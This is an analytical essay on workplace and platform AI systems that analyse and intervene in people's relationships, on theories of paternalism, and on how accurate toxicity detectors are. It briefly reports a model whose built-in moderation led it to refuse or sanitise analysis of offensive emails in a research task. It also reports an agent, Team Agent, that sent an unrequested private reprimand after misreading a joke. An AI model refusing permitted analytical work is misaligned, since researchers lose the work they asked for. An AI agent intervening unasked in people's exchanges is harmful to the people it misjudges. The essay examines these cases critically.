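# Paternalism and autonomy in AI systems that analyse and intervene in people's social interactions at work and online

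## What do these systems do to people's relationships?

Some AI systems analyse a group's messages, meetings or social-media feeds and act on the relationships between its members. Employers place them in team chats, and platforms build them into comment boxes and feeds, often saying they want to help people feel better or get on better. These systems act on at least two people at once, sometimes when none of them asked for it, whereas a chatbot that one person consults in private affects other people only indirectly.

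*Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* (Qadri, Denton and colleagues, 2026) describes one such system, "Team Agent", which ran for five months in more than 20 teams at a large technology company and had its own account in their chats and documents. It filed bugs and scheduled meetings, but its designers also wanted it to support teams by "elevating interpersonal connection", and it could act unprompted. In a channel of 1,500 people, it nudged two users who were dominating the conversation towards a side thread, and a participant thought it had handled this nicely. In another team, it processed a sarcastic joke as serious and sent someone a private message criticising the joke's language and mood.

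The online games platform Roblox (2026) announced in March that AI would rewrite players' chat messages, starting with profanity. Previously, a message such as "Hurry TF up!" appeared on everyone's screen as a row of hash marks. Now other players see "Hurry up!", and everyone in the chat is told that the message was reworded, according to Techdirt's *Roblox Rolls Out AI-Powered Real-Time Rephrasing Of Profanity Within Chat*. Roblox says the aim is civility, and it expects players to learn the rules from the corrections. Its earlier experiments with chat notifications and time-outs cut filtered messages by 5% and consequences from abuse reports by 6%. Those experiments did not test rewriting, and the figures measure rule-breaking rather than whether players get on.

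*Wellbeing AI* is AI that people use to measure or improve how people feel, function or get on with each other. A *relational intervention* is an action by an AI system meant to change how people in a group treat, reach or see one another. The nudge in the big channel and the reworded chat message are both examples. A *deployer* is the employer, platform or administrator that puts such a system into use with a group.

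### Hamada and Kanai's classification

Hamada and Kanai (2022), in *AI Agents for Facilitating Social Interactions and Wellbeing*, sorted wellbeing AI along two axes. An application either analyses or intervenes, and it deals with either an individual or a group. Their own examples fill the four cells:

| | Analysis | Intervention |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Individual** | Screening a person's social-media posts for signs of poor mental health | Woebot, a chatbot that offers cognitive behavioural therapy |
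| **Group** | Recognising a group's emotion from images, sound or video | Sunny, a messenger chatbot that promotes positive messages within groups of four |

In 2022 most applications belonged in the top row. For group intervention, Hamada and Kanai could list only Sunny and a few discussion facilitators, including a chatbot that suggests topics to strangers and a small robot that shapes who talks in a team. They also observed that research on analysing groups had not yet merged with research on intervening in them. Team Agent now combines the two by following the channel, classifying an exchange as derailing and sending the nudge.

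The line between analysis and intervention is also less clear than it looks in a grid. In 2021 Facebook was testing "Conflict Alerts", which SiliconANGLE (2021) described as a feature that detects "contentious or unhealthy conversations" in a Facebook group and notifies its administrators. The software only analyses, and the administrator decides what to do next, but a member reprimanded after an alert has experienced an intervention that began with the software.

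### The whole group, or the ties inside it

Hamada and Kanai use the term *relational approach* for applying AI agents to interactions between people, and they distinguish two versions of it. In one, the agent analyses the dynamics of the group as a whole, without considering who is close to whom, and communicates with all the members. For example, it might track total conversation time and prompt everyone when conversation dwindles.

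In the other version, the agent analyses the one-to-one interactions within the group, then acts on a particular connection, or on a particular member because of their connections. In Hamada and Kanai's example, the mediator uses one member's familiarity with another by asking the first to draw the second into a discussion. This version takes much more computation because the number of pairs grows faster than the number of people. A group of 5 contains 10 pairs, and a group of 20 contains 190. In 2022, Hamada and Kanai thought computing power was probably sufficient for groups of a few members.

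A later summary, *AI agents for facilitating social interactions and wellbeing* (Hamada, 2023), connected the tie-by-tie version with social network interventions, a public health technique that strengthens, deletes or transfers ties between people to promote healthier behaviour. This makes the proposal sound much less gentle than "facilitation", since an agent that followed it would have some influence over who is friends with whom.

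The two versions also differ in what members can see. If an agent addresses the whole group, everyone reads the same message and anyone can dispute it. If it privately asks one member to include another, the second member notices only that a colleague has become friendlier. Hamada and Kanai call the distinction tentative, and current designs combine both approaches. Spritz, the Discord mediator in *Exploring AI-Supported Disciplinary Mediation in Student Project Teams' Text-Based Communication* (2026), had a public channel for the team and a private one for each participant. Hamada and Kanai want members to determine which interventions are permissible, because some may suit one group and not another.

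### How a typical system works

These systems tend to follow the same cycle of collecting data, drawing an inference, comparing it with a target, acting, and checking the result. An experiment on X during the 2024 US election season is a good example because its designers published each step. The experiment, reported in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024), tested whether changing people's feeds would change how supporters of one party feel about the other.

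The 1,256 participants had agreed to install a browser extension, which intercepted their feed and sent it to a server. Workplace systems instead use data from chat, documents, calendars or audio. Collecting such data without asking people to report it is called *passive sensing*.

A language model identified the political posts and counted how many of eight attitudes each one expressed, including partisan animosity, social distrust and support for undemocratic practices. A post that expressed at least four counted as polarizing. Before the intervention started, about a third of the political posts that participants viewed met that standard, or roughly a tenth of everything in their feeds. The researchers chose the cut-off, and if they had set it at three or five, the system would have demoted a different set of people's posts. Workplace systems make comparable inferences about sentiment,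 toxicity or conflict. They face an added difficulty because, as Hamada and Kanai note, a group's emotion is not simply the sum of its members' emotions.

Someone also has to decide what counts as an improvement, and the usual terms, such as "cooperation", "healthy communication" and "civility", leave most of that decision open. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five ways of re-ranking feeds on Facebook, Reddit and X, all described as "prosocial". One algorithm raised posts with qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning, and a variant of it also pushed down insults and moral outrage. Another replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected both average Republicans and average Democrats to value. Of the remaining two, one looked for posts in which liberals or conservatives act against type, and the other added articles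 from 95 news sources. These algorithms reflect different ideas of what better relations between political opponents require. A team that enjoys arguing and a team that avoids it would likewise define "healthy communication" differently, but the deployer chooses the definition the system uses.

In the arm of the X experiment that reduced exposure, the extension moved every polarizing post far down the feed. It moved an average of 85 posts per user per day, but the median was 22, so a few heavy users pulled the average up. Participants who kept scrolling would still reach the demoted posts. An agent in a team chat can take more kinds of action, including sending an emoji, messaging the group, messaging someone privately and proposing a meeting.

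**Feedback.** Piccardi and colleagues asked participants, in small surveys inside the feed and again afterwards, how warmly they felt towards the other party on a scale from 0 to 100. In the follow-up survey, those who had seen less polarizing content were about two points warmer than the control group. Few commercial products measure feelings between people so directly. Edits, clicks and abuse reports are easier to collect, but if a product's makers tune it on edited comments, it will get better at producing edited comments, whether or not users like each other more. Users can also get feedback about the rules, as on Roblox, where the sender and other users learn which words are forbidden and which are allowed, respectively.

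### How far an action reaches

The actions these systems can take differ in how much they affect a relationship. One can rank them roughly by who else learns something about a person and how much changes between people before they have had a chance to agree to it.

Private reports affect relationships least. Microsoft's Viva Insights, which analyses how people work, shows personal insights only to the person they describe, so a relationship changes only if that person decides to act on them.

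Even when they don't identify individuals, group summaries give managers a picture of the group that its members may never see. Viva Insights shows managers and leaders indicators of wellbeing and team culture, provided the team reaches a minimum size. According to Microsoft's *Organization insights in Viva Insights*, the employer's own administrator sets that minimum. *How Walmart, Delta, Chevron and Starbucks are using AI*, a 2024 CNBC report carried by The Nightly, describes a tool from a company called Aware that analyses staff messages for sentiment and toxicity. It lets employers see how workers of a certain age group or region are responding to a new policy. Aware says this tool cannot flag individual names.

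AI systems can suggest changes while a person is still deciding what to write. On the neighbourhood network Nextdoor, an AI "Kindness Reminder" proposes gentler wording for comments that the system has flagged. Nextdoor has also tested an assistant that drafts revisions of whole posts for the writer to review and edit. In its transparency report, Nextdoor states that 36% of the people who saw the reminder edited or withheld their comment. This figure combines people who found a kinder way to disagree with people who gave up on disagreeing, which are quite different outcomes for their relationship with the person they were answering.

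An unrequested message, like Team Agent's note about the joke, goes further because colleagues have already reacted to what was said. The agent is commenting on an exchange between people, and the recipient has to work out whether the colleagues took it the same way as the agent did.

Changing a feed or a tie goes further because it alters what people see of each other without offering them anything to accept or decline. Hamada and Kanai suspected that a visible agent might influence people more than AI without one, such as a recommendation system, because people pay attention to agents and come to trust them. But feed ranking works without people's attention. In the X experiment, 74.2% of participants reported no noticeable impact on their experience, although all of them knew they had installed an extension. Roblox's rewriting also belongs at this level because other players read a sentence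 that the sender did not write, though they do get a notice.

A system can reach many people and still affect them only slightly. Stray and colleagues changed the feeds of several thousand people for up to six months and compared them with a control group. The index of hostility between political parties fell by about 0.03 standard deviations, and there was no detectable effect on wellbeing. A single clumsy private message could easily matter more to the person who gets it.

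A report to a manager is the most far-reaching intervention, because it involves someone with power over the person's hours and pay. Aware sells a separate tool that can identify individuals in cases of extreme threats or other behaviour that the client has specified in advance. Vendors also offer software that they say can spot bullying managers, according to Human Resources Director's *AI is learning to detect bullying bosses. Should you trust it?* (2026).

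### The headset that listens for "thank you"

The restaurant chain Burger King is the best-documented case of a company turning everyday friendliness into data for managers. Scientific American's *Bosses are using AI to spy on employees' productivity* describes "Patty", a chatbot in staff headsets that tracks whether cashiers neglect to say please and thank you. The article is a reprint of a piece Chris Woolston wrote for Knowable Magazine, the journalistic arm of the publisher Annual Reviews. WSOC TV also ran it under his name in October, as *Your boss is watching you* (2026). Woolston linked to a Guardian story from February for the claim about Patty.

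Reporting from the same week was a little more cautious. Durbin (2026) reported in the Associated Press story *Burger King tests OpenAI-powered headsets* that the chain was testing the headsets in 500 US restaurants, mainly to answer questions about recipes and warn of low stock, and was "exploring" their use for customer service. The system can register key words such as "welcome", "please" and "thank you" and share that information with managers. Burger King told the AP that it meant Patty as a coaching tool and said, "It's not about scoring individuals or enforcing scripts." Deseret News (2026) added that the system switches on when a customer pulls into the drive-through and stops when the interaction ends.

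By late November, the trade outlet QSR Web's *AI employee monitoring raises new questions, concerns* (2026) was reporting on an investigation by the news site Capital & Main into technology that Domino's, Papa Johns and Burger King use or are testing. Some of these systems produce individual scores and rankings that can affect scheduling, discipline and job security. QSR Web does not link the scores to a particular chain, so its article does not contradict Burger King's statement. But in a small restaurant there is little difference between a team's pattern and a person's score, because if one employee works the drive-through for a whole shift, the drive-through count covers only that employee.

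*Paternalism* is interfering with a person's choices without their consent, for their own good. A headset like Patty that counts thank-yous for the customers' sake may be intrusive, but it is not paternalistic. A private message meant to keep someone from getting into trouble with colleagues over a joke might be. *Autonomy* is a person's capacity and opportunity to act on their own reasons and values. A cashier who says "thank you" only because the headset is counting has slightly less autonomy in that moment. A *nudge* changes how options are presented to steer a person's choice, without removing any options or making them much harder or more expensive to choose. Nextdoor's reminder is a nudge because the writer can still post the original comment, but Roblox's rewriting is not.

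*Consent* is a person's free and informed agreement to what others do to them or with what is theirs. In a shared space, someone can give *consent to presence*, which is agreeing that an AI agent may be there, without giving *consent to processing*, which is agreeing that it may read, store and draw inferences from what people say there. An employee may be glad to have an agent in the team channel to schedule meetings but not want it to assess the mood of her jokes.

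## When is an intervention paternalistic, and when can that be justified?

Suppose Ruth and Tom are quarrelling in their team's chat about a missed deadline, and Ruth types a furious reply. An AI assistant monitoring the chat could warn her about her tone before she sends the reply, hold the reply back, or rearrange the week's meetings so that she and Tom never meet. Whether any of these interventions is paternalistic depends on how far it interferes with Ruth's choices and on why her employer set the assistant up to do it.

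The philosopher Gerald Dworkin, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* entry, proposes that X acts paternalistically towards Y by doing Z if:

1. Z interferes with Y's liberty or autonomy;
2. Y has not consented; and
3. X does Z only because X believes that it will make Y better off, or otherwise serve Y's interests or values.

Holding back the message clearly interferes with Ruth's liberty, since she has decided to say something to Tom and can't. A warning leaves her free to press send. Dworkin does not think that a warning label on a cigarette packet interferes with a smoker's liberty or autonomy, so on his definition a tone warning probably isn't paternalistic either. (Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularised nudging, do call it "libertarian paternalism", but Dworkin thinks "benevolence" would describe what they mean just as well.)

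Rearranging the meetings is harder to classify. Dworkin describes a father who doubts that one of his children can handle money, so he leaves that child's share to a sibling, with instructions to spend it in the child's interest. The child has no legal claim to the inheritance, so it is hard to say what liberty the father interferes with. Similarly, Ruth has no obvious claim to decide who attends which meeting.

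The second condition can be met even if Ruth doesn't object, because she may not know what is happening. An employer therefore can't avoid the charge of paternalism by having the assistant move the meetings without telling her.

### One act, three reasons

The third condition concerns the reasons of the people who chose the assistant's settings. Suppose the assistant holds Ruth's message until the next morning. If her employer wanted to save staff from sending things they will regret, the delay is paternalism towards Ruth. If the employer wanted to spare Tom a tirade, it is protection of others. If the employer wanted to stop rows from delaying product releases, it is just management in the firm's interest.

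These reasons need different defences. Dworkin's earlier article, also called *Paternalism*, begins with the principle John Stuart Mill defended in *On Liberty*, usually called the harm principle. Mill held that people may interfere with someone's liberty of action only for "self-protection", by which he meant protecting people from each other, not from themselves. An employer can appeal to this principle on Tom's behalf if the message would harm him and not just annoy him, but can't appeal to it on Ruth's behalf.

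The principle does not justify intervening for the sake of the firm's output either. For that, an employer would have to argue that Ruth's job gives it a say over how she uses a work channel, which is often true. But the employer then risks what *Beneficent Intelligence* (London and Heidari, 2023) calls exploitation. The paper gives a formal account of what it takes for an AI system to benefit people. In this account, a paternalist tries to benefit the person whose behaviour they influence, while an exploiter seeks a material advantage for somebody else. Employers routinely seek such an advantage without exploiting anyone, if the terms are fair and the staff know them. An employer who tells Ruth that the delay is for her wellbeing when it is for the release schedule has also misled her.

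Most employers would have all three reasons at once. Dworkin admits that this is a problem for his third condition, because "only" may be too strong. Taken literally, it means that an employer who cares even slightly about output never acts paternalistically. Groll (2018), in *Paternalism and Rights*, uses "only or overridingly" instead. This seems better, though outsiders will often struggle to tell which reason is overriding.

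One way to find out why an employer intervenes is to remove the possible reasons one at a time and see whether the assistant still does the same thing. If Tom says he would rather have Ruth's messages as she wrote them, and the assistant still holds them back, then the employer isn't doing it because Tom wants protection. If the assistant delays Ruth's angry messages but lets through those of the sales director who brings in the most revenue, the employer's reason probably has to do with revenue.

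### Restricting one person for the good of another

In the standard examples of paternalism, the person restricted is also the person protected, like a swimmer kept out of the sea when no lifeguard is there. Dworkin calls this *pure* paternalism. In *impure* paternalism, the restriction also falls on people whom nobody is trying to protect. His example is a ban on making cigarettes, which restricts manufacturers to protect smokers. Although the manufacturers are harming other people, the ban is not an ordinary use of the harm principle, because the smokers have accepted the risk. If the state overrides their informed choice in order to protect them, the justification is paternalistic.

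Quarrels in a group can work in the same way. If Tom wants to know what Ruth thinks of him, holding her message back for his sake is paternalism towards Tom, and Ruth is in the position of the cigarette manufacturer. So protecting others is a complete answer to the charge of paternalism only where those others haven't chosen to take the risk. If a platform softens insults between friends who enjoy insulting each other, both friends can object that it is being paternalistic towards them.

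Feeds separate the two roles even further. When a platform demotes a hostile post to protect readers' peace of mind, the author loses part of an audience and the readers lose something they might have wanted to see. The author can object to being restricted for other people's benefit, and readers who didn't ask for this can object to paternalism. These objections need separate answers. In the experiment on X described above, the readers had agreed to take part, which answers the charge of paternalism but not the authors' objection.

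A system that monitors for anger can also be unfair, because it will tend to restrict whoever expresses it. If Tom has missed three deadlines and politely blamed Ruth for all of them, the assistant protects him from a complaint he deserves, and Ruth bears the burden of keeping the peace. Scheduling the two apart spreads the burden more evenly, but it also changes Tom's week to address a problem he may not think he has.

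### Whose decision was it?

Some philosophers think that who benefits doesn't determine whether an act is paternalistic. In Seana Shiffrin's account, which Groll quotes, A acts paternalistically towards B when A substitutes their own judgement or agency for B's, on a matter that is legitimately B's to control, because A thinks their own judgement is better. A doesn't have to be trying to help B. Cornell (2015), in *A Third Theory of Paternalism*, mentions Shiffrin's example of someone at an academic discussion who takes over another person's question because they want to hear it put properly.

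This is close to what rewriting software does. Suppose the assistant rephrases Ruth's message because the firm thinks it knows better than she does how to talk to Tom. On Shiffrin's account, that can be paternalistic even if the firm's only concern is the release date. We can still sort interventions by beneficiary to work out which justification the firm needs, but this can't settle whether the firm has treated Ruth disrespectfully.

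Shiffrin also thinks that a person can act paternalistically while staying within their own rights. Groll tests this with a story about Fatima, whose doctors have warned her that loud concerts may destroy her hearing. Her friend Rob knows that she will take his car to the next one, so he hides his car keys. He hasn't violated any property right of hers, but many people would call what he did paternalistic. Similarly, the employer who rearranges Ruth's meetings may be entitled to set the calendar, but it is still using the calendar to manage her relationship with Tom for her own good.

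Groll's explanation is that competent adults have a right to be the only ones who act solely or overridingly for their own good, so anyone else needs authorisation to do so. He thinks we usually have implicit permission to throw surprise parties, and that close relationships give each partner a limited authority to look after the other. He makes a similar argument about a professor who requires students to hand in drafts. Taking a job plausibly authorises an employer to direct someone's work, but it's less clear that it authorises the employer to improve her friendships.

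Cornell disagrees with Shiffrin about motive. He thinks paternalism is wrong for the same reason an insult is wrong, because it expresses the idea that the other person can't judge well for herself, whatever the actor intended. He compares two husbands of women who work too much. One turns up at his wife's office, announces that he has had her meetings moved, and more or less drags her off sailing. The other always respects his wife's decisions, but he hides her phone where she'll forget it, gets their daughter to ring and say she misses her, and is slow to pass on messages from work. The first husband uses more force, yet Cornell finds the second more objectionable. If he is right, a tone prompt on every third message could be worse than a single open intervention, although Ruth can dismiss each prompt with a click.

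His view has the practical advantage that nobody needs to work out what an assistant, or the committee that configured it, was thinking. But Fox (2019), in *What's Special about the Insult of Paternalism?*, argues that the insult is just one form of a more general failure to respect people, and that the search for a special insult has led theorists to abandon the idea that a paternalist acts for the other person's sake. Without that idea, it is difficult to distinguish paternalism from ordinary bossiness, and Shiffrin's seminar example does look a lot like bossiness.

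### Arguments for stepping in

**Impaired judgement.** Mill thought you could stop someone from walking onto a damaged bridge if there was no way to warn him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses this case to distinguish *soft* paternalists from *hard* ones. A soft paternalist would hold the man back only to find out whether he knows about the bridge, and would let him go if he does, even if he wants to die. A hard paternalist thinks it may sometimes be right to stop him anyway. The legal philosopher Joel Feinberg defended the soft view. He argued that when someone isn't acting fully voluntarily, others may give her information or point out a flaw in her reasoning, but must respect her choice if she then makes it voluntarily.

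Anger can make a choice less voluntary, and Ruth may well regret the message by morning. That is a decent argument for a short delay with a question such as "Do you still want to send this?", but not for blocking the message after she says yes.

The main objection is that "impaired" is easy to apply too broadly. Most people are tired or annoyed for some part of most working days. If this is enough to make their choices involuntary, soft paternalism allows nearly everything that hard paternalism does. Anger can also be a reasonable response to what somebody has done, and Ruth may see Tom's conduct more clearly today than she did when she was being patient with him. An employer who relies on this argument needs evidence that Ruth isn't in control of her actions, and her rudeness doesn't show that.

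Arneson's encyclopedia article *Paternalism* (1998) gives the simplest case for hard paternalism, which is that if we can prevent people from harming themselves, there is no reason not to. This argument is strongest when the harm is grave and permanent. Few people would object to an assistant that interrupted a quarrel because one participant seemed suicidal.

Arneson reports two replies from liberals. The first is that allowing paternalism does more harm than good in the long run, or at least less good than never allowing it. The second is that paternalism violates a right to autonomy even when the results are good. The first reply is especially strong against software, because an assistant applies the same rule to every quarrel in the firm, whereas a friend who confiscates Ruth's phone makes one decision about one evening. Dworkin points out that if we can't tell the cases where paternalism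 helps from those where it hurts, a consequentialist who judges by rules should reject paternalism altogether. The next section takes up the empirical question of how well these systems can tell such cases apart.

The source of the harm also matters. The worst thing likely to happen to Ruth is a disciplinary hearing, which her employer would run. If the firm holds back her message to protect her from its own punishment, it could protect her just as well by not punishing a single angry message.

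Feinberg's opposition to paternalism doesn't settle what a private employer may do. Arneson (2005), in *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism*, notes that this opposition is limited in scope. Feinberg accepted, for example, that a government could tax cigarettes partly to discourage smoking, and as far as Arneson can see, he took no position on whether private people may act on paternalistic reasons. A firm's interference with Ruth is less serious than a criminal law's because the firm can't imprison her, but more serious than a friend's because it can take away her income.

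**Help with a person's own goals.** I think the most attractive argument for interfering in cases like Ruth's is that it can help someone get what she herself wants.

Dworkin distinguishes *weak* paternalists, who interfere only with the means people choose, from *strong* ones, who also interfere with their ends. If Ruth wants Tom to finish his part of the project and her message will make him resist, a weak paternalist has grounds to intervene. If she wants to end their collaboration, or thinks bluntness is a virtue, only a strong paternalist would stop her. An employer who hopes the prompts will make Ruth a kinder person goes further, and is practising what Dworkin calls moral paternalism.

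The obvious objection is that somebody has to work out what Ruth's goals are. London and Heidari give a strict answer to this problem.

### London and Heidari's four conditions

Their model starts from *Q*, the set of lives open to a person, where each life is a combination of things she can do and be. Her considered values, *v*, give each life a separate score on each of her goals, so her career and her friendships never have to be measured on a single scale. *M*(*Q*, *v*) is the set of lives in *Q* that no other life in *Q* beats. One life beats another if it is at least as good for every goal and better for at least one.

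An interaction with an AI system changes *Q* into a new set, *Q′*. London and Heidari hold that this is permissible only if, for every life *b* in *M*(*Q*, *v*), there is some *b′* in *Q′* such that *v*(*b′*) is at least as good as *v*(*b*) on every goal. The system may remove options, but it has to leave Ruth something as good as each of her best ones. It must also leave her able to live above a basic minimum, which includes having relationships with other people. Delaying one message would almost always meet these conditions. Keeping Ruth away from Tom for months might not, if he is the only person who can teach her the work she wants to do.

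The model also separates *v* from *u*, the preferences that a person happens to act on at a given moment. Paternalism can count as assistance when the two come apart. London and Heidari's example is a pair of friends talking on a subway platform. One of them wants the uptown train but is so absorbed in the conversation that he boards the downtown one, and his friend drags him off it. They think that this is justified because it meets four conditions:

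- the friend knows what he would choose if he were well informed and had thought about it;
- he is ignorant of a fact that would change his choice;
- there is no way to inform him in time; and
- the burden of the interference doesn't outweigh the risk of leaving him alone.

Stopping the whole train, or injuring him, would fail the last condition.

Ruth's case fails most of these conditions. The assistant can at best guess at her considered values, and London and Heidari expect such guesses to be wrong often. She may know exactly how Tom will take the message, in which case she isn't ignorant of anything. Most importantly, the assistant can inform her, for example by telling her that Tom is on leave for a bereavement or that the deadline moved. The condition that the person can't be informed is easy to meet on a subway platform but very hard to meet in a chat window, and I think this rules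 out most blocking of messages for the sender's own good.

London and Heidari accept that justified paternalism is probably rare and that designers should minimise it. The exceptions they describe are mostly systems that people set up for themselves. Someone who knows that he sends regrettable messages when drunk can install software that makes him solve maths problems first. An older person can have a system disconnect scam calls. In these cases, it matters that the person chose the restriction in advance and that it is limited in time and extent. Ruth could do the same by telling the assistant to hold anything she writes to Tom after six o'clock. This arguably isn't paternalism, since she has consented, though she may disagree when she is typing at half past six. Her permission covers only her own messages, so it doesn't allow the assistant to rearrange Tom's meetings.

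### Facebook's Click-Gap

A platform can't ask what each user would want in each case, so its defenders need a more general argument. The best-developed one concerns information rather than quarrels. In April 2019, Facebook began using a measure called Click-Gap, which compares how many clicks a website gets from Facebook with how many it gets from elsewhere. Sites that do well only on Facebook are more likely to carry fake news, so Facebook ranked posts linking to them lower in everyone's feed, whether or not users wanted this.

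Donohue (2023), in *Click-Gap, paternalism, and tech giants' relationships with their users*, replies to Alan Rubel, Clinton Castro and Adam Pham, who defend the policy in *Algorithms and Autonomy*. They consider Click-Gap a case of *epistemic paternalism*, which means acting to improve what people know or believe, whatever their wishes, and just because it might make them better informed. Unlike Dworkin's definition of paternalism, theirs doesn't require any interference with liberty or autonomy.

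Rubel, Castro and Pham think Click-Gap is justified because everyone affected could reasonably endorse it. They argue that it doesn't threaten users' freedom and is unlikely to harm them. Nor does it threaten users' autonomy, on the view that people's attitudes are their own if they would endorse them on reflection. The publishers of the demoted sites lose something, but the benefits far outweigh that loss. Rubel, Castro and Pham conclude that policies like this should be a permanent feature of the internet.

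Donohue likes Click-Gap but disagrees with the argument. She doubts that the policy was paternalistic even by their definition, since Meta, Facebook's owner, surely had commercial motives too, and its research suggested that users wanted something like it. She also thinks their definition is too broad, because it would count a driver as a paternalist if he stopped at a red light just because he didn't want to hurt a pedestrian, without caring whether she would like him to stop.

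Her main objection is that the charge of paternalism amounts to bad moral advice for companies. She imagines an ethics committee at a fictional company that wants to adopt Click-Gap. Adopting it for the users' good would be paternalistic, but adopting it purely for profit would not. The easiest way for the company to avoid paternalism is therefore to stop caring about its users, which is absurd.

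Donohue argues that a company isn't the right kind of party to treat people paternalistically, because it isn't their parent or carer. This is her answer to the possible objection that companies should aim to do what is justified, and that paternalism sometimes is. She also doesn't see why anyone should ask whether a policy is paternalistic if the answer makes no difference to the verdict on it.

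Donohue would rather ask who is entitled to decide. She may make her son wear a coat when it is freezing, but if she insisted on the colour, she would be deciding something that should be up to him. Building on Shiffrin, she uses the term *sphere of legitimate agency* for the area in which a person is entitled to decide. She thinks Facebook's feed belongs to a mixed sphere, shared by the company, its users and society. She offers three tentative reasons: the platform is enormous, people depend on it for things they can't get elsewhere, and users helped to build it on the understanding that it worked in a certain way.

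Sharing control doesn't necessarily mean that each user can opt out. Donohue is sceptical of a strict right to opt out, partly because no arrangement of the feed is morally neutral and opting out could defeat a policy meant to protect society from misinformation. She suggests that elected officials or regulators might be better placed to decide.

Her argument applies only in part to Ruth's team. A team chat isn't enormous, but Ruth depends on it more than most people depend on Facebook, because she can't leave it without leaving her job. But the case against letting her opt out is weaker, because a user who keeps seeing fake news may spread it to others, while turning off a prompt meant for Ruth's own wellbeing mainly affects her. Tom has a stake only if the prompt was meant to protect him, which is one reason to keep asking about motives even if Donohue is right that they don't settle the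 matter.

### What a justified intervention would need

Taken together, these arguments support a fairly demanding set of conditions for interfering with someone in a group:

1. The deployer says whose good the intervention serves, and would still carry it out if its other reasons disappeared.
2. The matter is the deployer's to decide, or the people whose matter it is have authorised the deployer to act. (What counts as valid consent at work is a question for later.)
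3. If the aim is to protect the person restricted, there is good evidence that her choice is uninformed or involuntary, and that the intervention serves goals she actually holds.
4. If the aim is to protect someone else, the harm is real and that person hasn't knowingly accepted it.
5. The system informs before it interferes, unless there is no time or the person asked in advance to be stopped.
6. The burden is proportionate, counting what it costs everyone in the group, and the restriction on a person for her own good ends once she has made an informed and voluntary choice.

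A warning to Ruth can meet these conditions fairly easily if it tells her something useful and doesn't appear every time she is curt. Holding her message for a few minutes can meet them too, if she can release it. Holding it indefinitely is justified only if there is a serious threat to Tom, and then it is no longer paternalism towards Ruth, because the aim is to protect him. Scheduling the two of them apart is the hardest to justify as being for their own good, because it affects them both, they may not notice it, and the employer could ask them instead.

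## Can the systems judge a group correctly and improve its wellbeing?

Good intentions don't justify intervening in Ruth and Tom's quarrel if the assistant has misread it or if intervening doesn't help them. Researchers have tested both accuracy and benefit, though rarely in the same study. Most of what they know about accuracy comes from comparing a model's labels with human judgements of the same messages.

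### What a bullying scanner can see

Vendors such as Smarsh and Global Relay sell tools that use language models to search emails, chats and meeting transcripts for bullying and harassment. Older filters looked for keywords, while these tools weigh tone, context and patterns that recur over thousands of conversations. Christopher To, who teaches human resource management at Rutgers University, told Human Resources Director that the tools have advantages over human observers because they can follow a manager's messages to many subordinates over several years and read exchanges that no third person saw. A manager who is vicious only in private messages might otherwise escape notice for a long time.

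To also noted that the software misses whatever happens in person and has only fragments of any relationship to go on. A harsh sentence might come from a manager who is setting a legitimate limit or joking with someone she knows well. A better model would not fix this, because the missing information isn't in the messages. If Tom apologises to Ruth in the corridor, an assistant that reads only the chat will still treat them as being in conflict. It could also miss that everyone has stopped inviting a colleague to lunch, because that colleague may never receive an abusive message.

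### Tests on real and doctored messages

In one of the largest recent tests, *A Low-Cost Human-in-the-Loop Investigation of Toxicity on GitHub at Scale*, Rahman, Imran and Damevski (2026) studied 124,757 public conversations on GitHub, where programmers report bugs and review each other's code. Toxicity there is often condescending or dismissive rather than openly hostile, so GitHub is a reasonable stand-in for an office. The researchers tested Nemotron-3-Super, a model with 120 billion parameters, on 898 conversations that people had already labelled. It classified all 696 harmless conversations correctly but found only 101 of the 202 toxic ones.

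For the full collection, they used a much smaller model, Ministral, with a prompt that defined toxicity specifically for GitHub. It labelled 805 conversations toxic. A second program flagged 1,874 conversations on which Ministral seemed likely to have made a mistake, and two of the researchers read them. They changed 169 labels, 155 of them from harmless to toxic, which brought the total to 946 toxic conversations, or 0.76%. They also checked 200 conversations that Ministral had labelled toxic and the second program had not flagged, and disagreed with only seven of those labels. The reviewers could see Ministral's labels, which may have made them more likely to agree.

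A toxicity detector can work well on its makers' data but badly on other data. ToxiShield is software that detects toxic comments in code reviews and proposes polite versions. In its makers' test, described in *Real-Time Toxicity Filtering for Open-Source Code Reviews* (2026), 98% of its flags were right and it found 96% of the toxic comments. Rahman and colleagues trained the detector using the makers' code and data, then ran it on 5,000 conversations from their own data. It often flagged isolated frustration or negative wording regardless of the surrounding discussion, and their published scores imply that only about one in ten of its flags was right. The makers had already noticed that it misses passive aggression and mockery.

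Akben and Satko (2025), in *Advancing Harmful Content Detection in Organizational Research*, inserted microaggressions (subtle slights) into half of a set of 1,000 workplace emails. When they simply asked a language model to identify these emails, 98% of its flags were correct, but it found only half of the microaggressions. They attributed the misses largely to the model's built-in content moderation, which can make it refuse to analyse offensive material or sanitise its answers.

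The alternative was a tournament in which the model read the emails in pairs and chose the more harmful one each time. The Elo system, which ranks chess players, turned these choices into a rating for each email. An email's rating rose more when it was chosen over a highly rated email than over a low-rated one. The tournament found 82% of the microaggressions, and 82% of its flags were correct.

### Why most alarms can be false

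The tournament did better than the simple question on those 1,000 emails, half of which contained a microaggression. It could do much worse than the simple question in a real office, because far fewer messages there are abusive.

Suppose that a firm's employees send 100,000 messages and that 100 of these are abusive. A detector catches 90% of the abusive messages and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It raises 90 true alarms and 999 false ones, so only about 8% of its flags are right. In general,

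share of flags that are right = *rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*)),

where *p* is the share of messages that are abusive, *r* is the share of those that the detector catches, and *f* is the share of harmless messages that it wrongly flags. When *p* is tiny, *f* matters far more than *r*. Even a detector that caught all 100 abusive messages would be right only 9% of the time if it still flagged 1% of the harmless ones. For half of the flags to be right in the original example, *f* would have to fall from 1% to about 0.09%.

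Akben and Satko's figures imply that the simple question wrongly flagged about 1% of the harmless emails and the tournament about 18%. If those rates held in the invented firm, the simple question would flag about 50 abusive emails and 1,000 harmless ones. The tournament would flag 82 abusive emails and about 18,000 harmless ones, so fewer than one in 200 of its flags would be correct. An employer could flag only the emails with the highest ratings, but would then miss more of the abuse.

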